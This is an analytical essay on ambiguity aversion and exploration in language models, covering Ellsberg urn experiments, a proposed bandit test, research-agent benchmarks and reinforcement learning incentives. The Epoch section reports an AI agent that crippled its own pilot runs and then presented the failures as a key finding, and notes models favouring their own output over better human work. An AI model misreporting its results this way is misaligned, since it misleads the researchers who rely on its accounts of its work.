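In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), language models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most models picked the urn with the known mix almost every time, which the paper describes as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. The models included Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, all small compared with the leading models of 2026.

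The description "far stronger" is doubtful because a model that answers the same question a hundred times is more like one person than like a hundred people. Among Trautmann and Zeckhauser's students, 77 per cent of those who made a single bet chose the known bag, and each of them might have done so every time if asked again. The frequency of a choice also doesn't measure how strongly the chooser prefers it. An ambiguity-neutral model that considers both colours equally likely has no reason to prefer either urn. If it broke ties with a rule such as "take the option with more information", it would pick the known urn every time without giving anything up.

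Researchers could measure the strength of a model's ambiguity aversion by making the known urn worse, as Ross and colleagues did with farmers in Laos. If the model still takes the known urn when only 20 of its 50 balls win, it is accepting a 40% chance of winning, rather than the 50% it estimates for the other urn, to avoid the unknown mix. If it switches when the known urn has 24 winning balls, the near-perfect score mostly reflected how the model breaks ties.

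Ellsberg's problem also appears in many textbooks, usually with the remark that most people prefer the urn whose contents are known. A model that chooses this urn may be repeating what people do rather than showing a preference that would affect its choices elsewhere.

The preference can shift without any change in the odds. *Sparks of Rationality* also steered models towards sadness, either with text in the prompt or by altering their internal activations. Altering the activations brought Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B closer to neutrality. Inducing a mood is different from changing the wording, but the result is still evidence against a fixed attitude, at least in those two models.

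Rewording the problem would test stability more directly. The experimenter could replace the balls with seeds or bus routes, reverse the order of the options and let the model pick the winning colour. A model with maxmin preferences should choose the same way each time. One that has only memorised the textbook answer might change its choice once the problem no longer looks like Ellsberg's. Labels affect bandit play, which is a reason to expect some instability here too.

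### A test that would separate the causes

A better test first varies only how much the model knows about an arm, holding the arm's estimated payoff and the number of remaining choices fixed. It then increases the number of remaining choices to see whether the model's choice reverses.

Suppose a model has one choice left between two boxes. Box A has paid out on 45 of 100 draws. Box B has paid out on 2 of 4 draws in one version of the problem and 50 of 100 in another. A greedy learner compares 0.50 with 0.45 and takes B in both versions. So does a Bayesian learner that starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely.

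A maxmin agent might start with beliefs that carry as much weight as two draws, without knowing how many of those two imaginary draws paid out. After two payouts in four draws, its estimate for B ranges from 2/6 to 4/6. Its worst case for B is 0.33, below A's worst case of 0.44, so the agent chooses A. After 50 payouts in 100 draws, its worst case for B is 0.49, so it chooses B. B paid out on half the draws both times, so only the amount of evidence changed the choice.

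A model that copies frequent actions would also choose A when A has 100 draws and B has four, but the longer horizon distinguishes it from the maxmin agent. With fifty choices left, the maxmin agent tries B even after seeing only four draws from it. It could, for example, draw from B four more times and stay with B only if at least three of those draws gave a reward. Under its worst prior, the agent loses about 0.47 on the four draws compared with playing A, and gains about 0.57 by staying with B after good results.

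| Learner | B paid 2 of 4, one choice left | B paid 50 of 100, one choice left | B paid 2 of 4, fifty choices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | B | B | B |
| Greedy | B | B | B |
| Maxmin | A | B | B |
| Copies the most frequent action | A | either | A |

The Bayesian and the greedy learner look alike in this table. An experimenter could tell them apart by raising A to 55 payouts in 100 draws and comparing what each learner picks with one choice left and with fifty left. The Bayesian would pick A with one choice left and the less-known version of B with fifty left, while the greedy learner would pick A in both cases.

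A model that still picks A with fifty choices left isn't necessarily copying the more frequent action in its history, because a more cautious maxmin agent would need a longer horizon before it tried B. To check, the experimenter could replace A's draws in the prompt with a statement of its payout rate and list only B's four draws. With one choice left, a model that copies what it sees should then pick B, while an ambiguity-averse model should still pick A.

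The experimenter can also give the model totals instead of a list of draws. If its choice changes, it was probably misreading the list. If the model avoids B, the experimenter can offer it a bet that B won't pay. A Bayesian who is pessimistic about B would prefer this bet to box A, but the maxmin agent would still choose A.

Given what Austin and colleagues found, experimenters should use meaningless labels and shuffle them at random. They should also tell the model plainly how many choices remain. The horizon task that Robert Wilson and colleagues used with people has much the same logic, but an experimenter testing a model can repeat every condition with the same learner, with no memory of earlier rounds carried over.

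### Choosing experiments for a living

Companies now use AI systems to run research, which offers far too many possible experiments to list as arms. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight unpublished tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code, so the tested model's programming skill mattered little. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

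Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching the best expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

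A failed experiment in TasteVal uses computing time but doesn't lower the final score, because only the submission that the model selects counts. The problem is therefore closer to sampling before a decision than to a bandit. Ambiguity aversion could still affect how a model spends its remaining hours. Suppose it can either tune its current method, which reliably adds 0.02 to the score, or try a new method that adds 0.10 with a probability somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5. A maxmin agent values the new method at 0.005 and keeps tuning, while a Bayesian who uses the midpoint probability values it at 0.0275 and tries it.

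Jaffe and Sherburn describe older models, such as OpenAI's o1, producing one valid solution and then mostly adjusting its settings for the rest of the run. Newer models do this less. After the first 30 hours, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs still improved the test score of their selected submission, compared with 43 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

A model can earn a high multiplier without exploring well, since one that begins with an excellent recipe can match the expert's score before it has learned much. Models have also become better at predicting how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several of them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Models have now closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run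 the experiment, so some of the efficiency may come from needing less exploration.

Thinking for longer seems to help too. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it searched the literature more widely. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38 per cent, although the confidence interval includes zero. If the gain is real, the model had been held back partly by unfinished reasoning, which a fixed dislike of the unknown would not explain well.

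The models' handling of noise looks even less like ambiguity aversion. In the strongest human runs, researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Without repeats, luck inflates the best score more as the number of attempts grows. If ten variants are equally good and a researcher runs each once, the best will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. A researcher who disliked not knowing whether a gain was real would presumably repeat the experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 behaved more like a learner that hadn't noticed the uncertainty.

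Every TasteVal task also provides a clear measure of progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see the scoring method. Without it, Opus 5.0 built its own test sets, often from public data selected as likely to resemble the hidden data.

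### Staying close to the first idea

In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

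A model that rates its first attempt as good has no reason to try again, whatever its attitude to ambiguity, so reliance on first attempts need not reflect caution. The model's preference for its own output suggests that such favourable ratings were part of the problem. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A few quick reruns with a larger budget would have exposed the mistake.

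Coming up with new ideas seems harder for AI systems than making improvements efficiently. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

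In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 official submissions by originality. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained something new to the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. Combining known methods may be sensible when there are 40 hours to improve a score, so a lack of invention is weak evidence of timidity.

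*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides better evidence of too little exploration. Independent runs of the same agent on the same research task often levelled off at very different scores, and the gaps remained after much more computing time. Each run seemed to stay within one region of possible solutions, which Papailiopoulos calls an idea basin. If the agents had explored well, the weaker runs should eventually have found what the stronger ones found.

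Papailiopoulos's remedy is to split the agent periodically into parallel copies. Each copy keeps the files and results so far but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 long tasks, this improved a normalised average score by 66 per cent over a single run, and by 44 per cent over the best of several independent runs with the same total computing time.

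Clearing the conversation leaves the results in the files, so untried ideas remain just as ambiguous. An agent that avoided new ideas because their prospects were unknown should keep avoiding them. The improvement therefore suggests that the agent's earlier text was keeping it from trying new ideas, much as frequent past actions do in a bandit. However, some of the gain may come from repeatedly selecting the best copy, and the two comparisons don't separate that from the effect of a fresh start.

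### What training rewards

If developers train a model on many tasks and reward only its average score, the best policy is that of a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of training tasks. If the unknown urns in training are mostly red as often as they are mostly black, a bet on either color wins half the time, and the reward gives the model no reason to prefer an urn known to be half red and half black. An aversion to ambiguity would have to come from somewhere else, such as human writing or raters who like cautious answers.

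Training a model to maximize its average score can still produce behaviour that looks like ambiguity aversion. Suppose one unknown urn in ten is rigged so that the player always loses, and the rest win half the time. Bets on unknown urns then win 45 per cent of the time, so the model should learn to prefer a known urn that wins 46 per cent of the time. Such a model is a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior that is accurate for its training tasks, not a maxmin agent. The same choice would be a mistake outside training, where no urns are rigged.

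The scoring rule also affects which approach a model learns. Suppose two approaches both average 0.5, but one always earns 0.5 and the other earns 0 or 1 with equal chances. A model rewarded for any result above 0.4 should learn to take the steady approach, while one rewarded only for results above 0.6 should learn to gamble. A researcher who saw only the model's choices might mistake either preference for an attitude toward ambiguity.

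Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a model tries. In the simplest version, each update on average changes the weight of approach i by an amount proportional to

p_i (r_i − r̄),

where p_i is how often the model uses the approach, r_i is the approach's average score and r̄ is the model's average score overall. An approach the model never uses gets no credit, however good it is. Suppose the usual approach works half the time, and a rare one works every time but appears in only one attempt in a thousand. If developers sample 16 attempts at a problem, there is a 98 per cent chance that none of them uses the rare approach. The average push towards it is about 250 times weaker than it would be if the model used it half the time.

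This is the learner's trap from the bandit models, but without ambiguity aversion. *LAD* (2026) cites a growing body of research arguing that too little exploration substantially limits current reinforcement learning for language models.

Yet in Schmied and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning made models explore more. The difference may lie in what the reward covers. In the Bayesian's one-trial problem with ten periods, the new arm has a 0.25 chance of being good. If developers reward each choice only for its immediate payoff, training discourages the trial, which earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm. Training encourages the trial if the reward also includes all later payoffs, because the trial then earns about 5.9 on average and playing safe earns 5. A model that gets only one scored answer per problem has no later round in which to benefit from exploring.

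### Bonuses for trying and penalties for harm

Developers can keep a model's behaviour varied by rewarding variety. A common method adds a bonus of β times the entropy of the model's choices, which is highest when the model uses all its approaches equally. The best policy then uses each approach with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the approach's score. Suppose three approaches score 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20. Without the bonus, the best policy always uses the first. At β = 0.1, it uses them 54, 45 and 1 per cent of the time. *LAD* describes a different method, which trains the model to match a whole distribution over answers, based on how much better than average each answer does, instead of only pursuing the highest-scoring answers.

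The entropy bonus encourages variety, which isn't quite the same as experimentation. If two approaches have equal scores, it treats them the same even if the model has tried one a million times and the other twice. A bonus that shrinks with each trial, like the margin in the upper-confidence-bound rule, steers the model toward the approaches it has tried least. Some of the methods that *LAD* reviews use this kind of optimism to train models on human ratings. According to *LAD*, many of them need a lot of computation because they have to estimate uncertainty or run additional models.

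Penalties for harm discourage exploration. Suppose an unfamiliar action usually earns 0.3 more than the familiar one but does serious damage 1 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 10 for the damage, the action is still better by 0.2 on average. With a penalty of 100, it is worse by 0.7. If developers then add a bonus of 1/√n for the nth trial, the bonus is 1 on the first trial and about 0.71 on the second, but falls below 0.7 on the third. A model that chooses the action with the higher total would therefore try the unfamiliar one twice and then stop. A bonus large enough to keep it exploring would expose it to the same 1 per cent risk of damage on every further trial.

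The penalty doesn't require ambiguity aversion either, because damage occurs at a definite rate in training. The difficulty starts with actions that training didn't include. A model that treats them all as dangerous will avoid harmless ones too, like the cautious agent in the trap bandit. Training in a simulation where damage has no consequences can instead teach a model to try actions without regard to damage, and the model may keep doing so in settings where damage matters.
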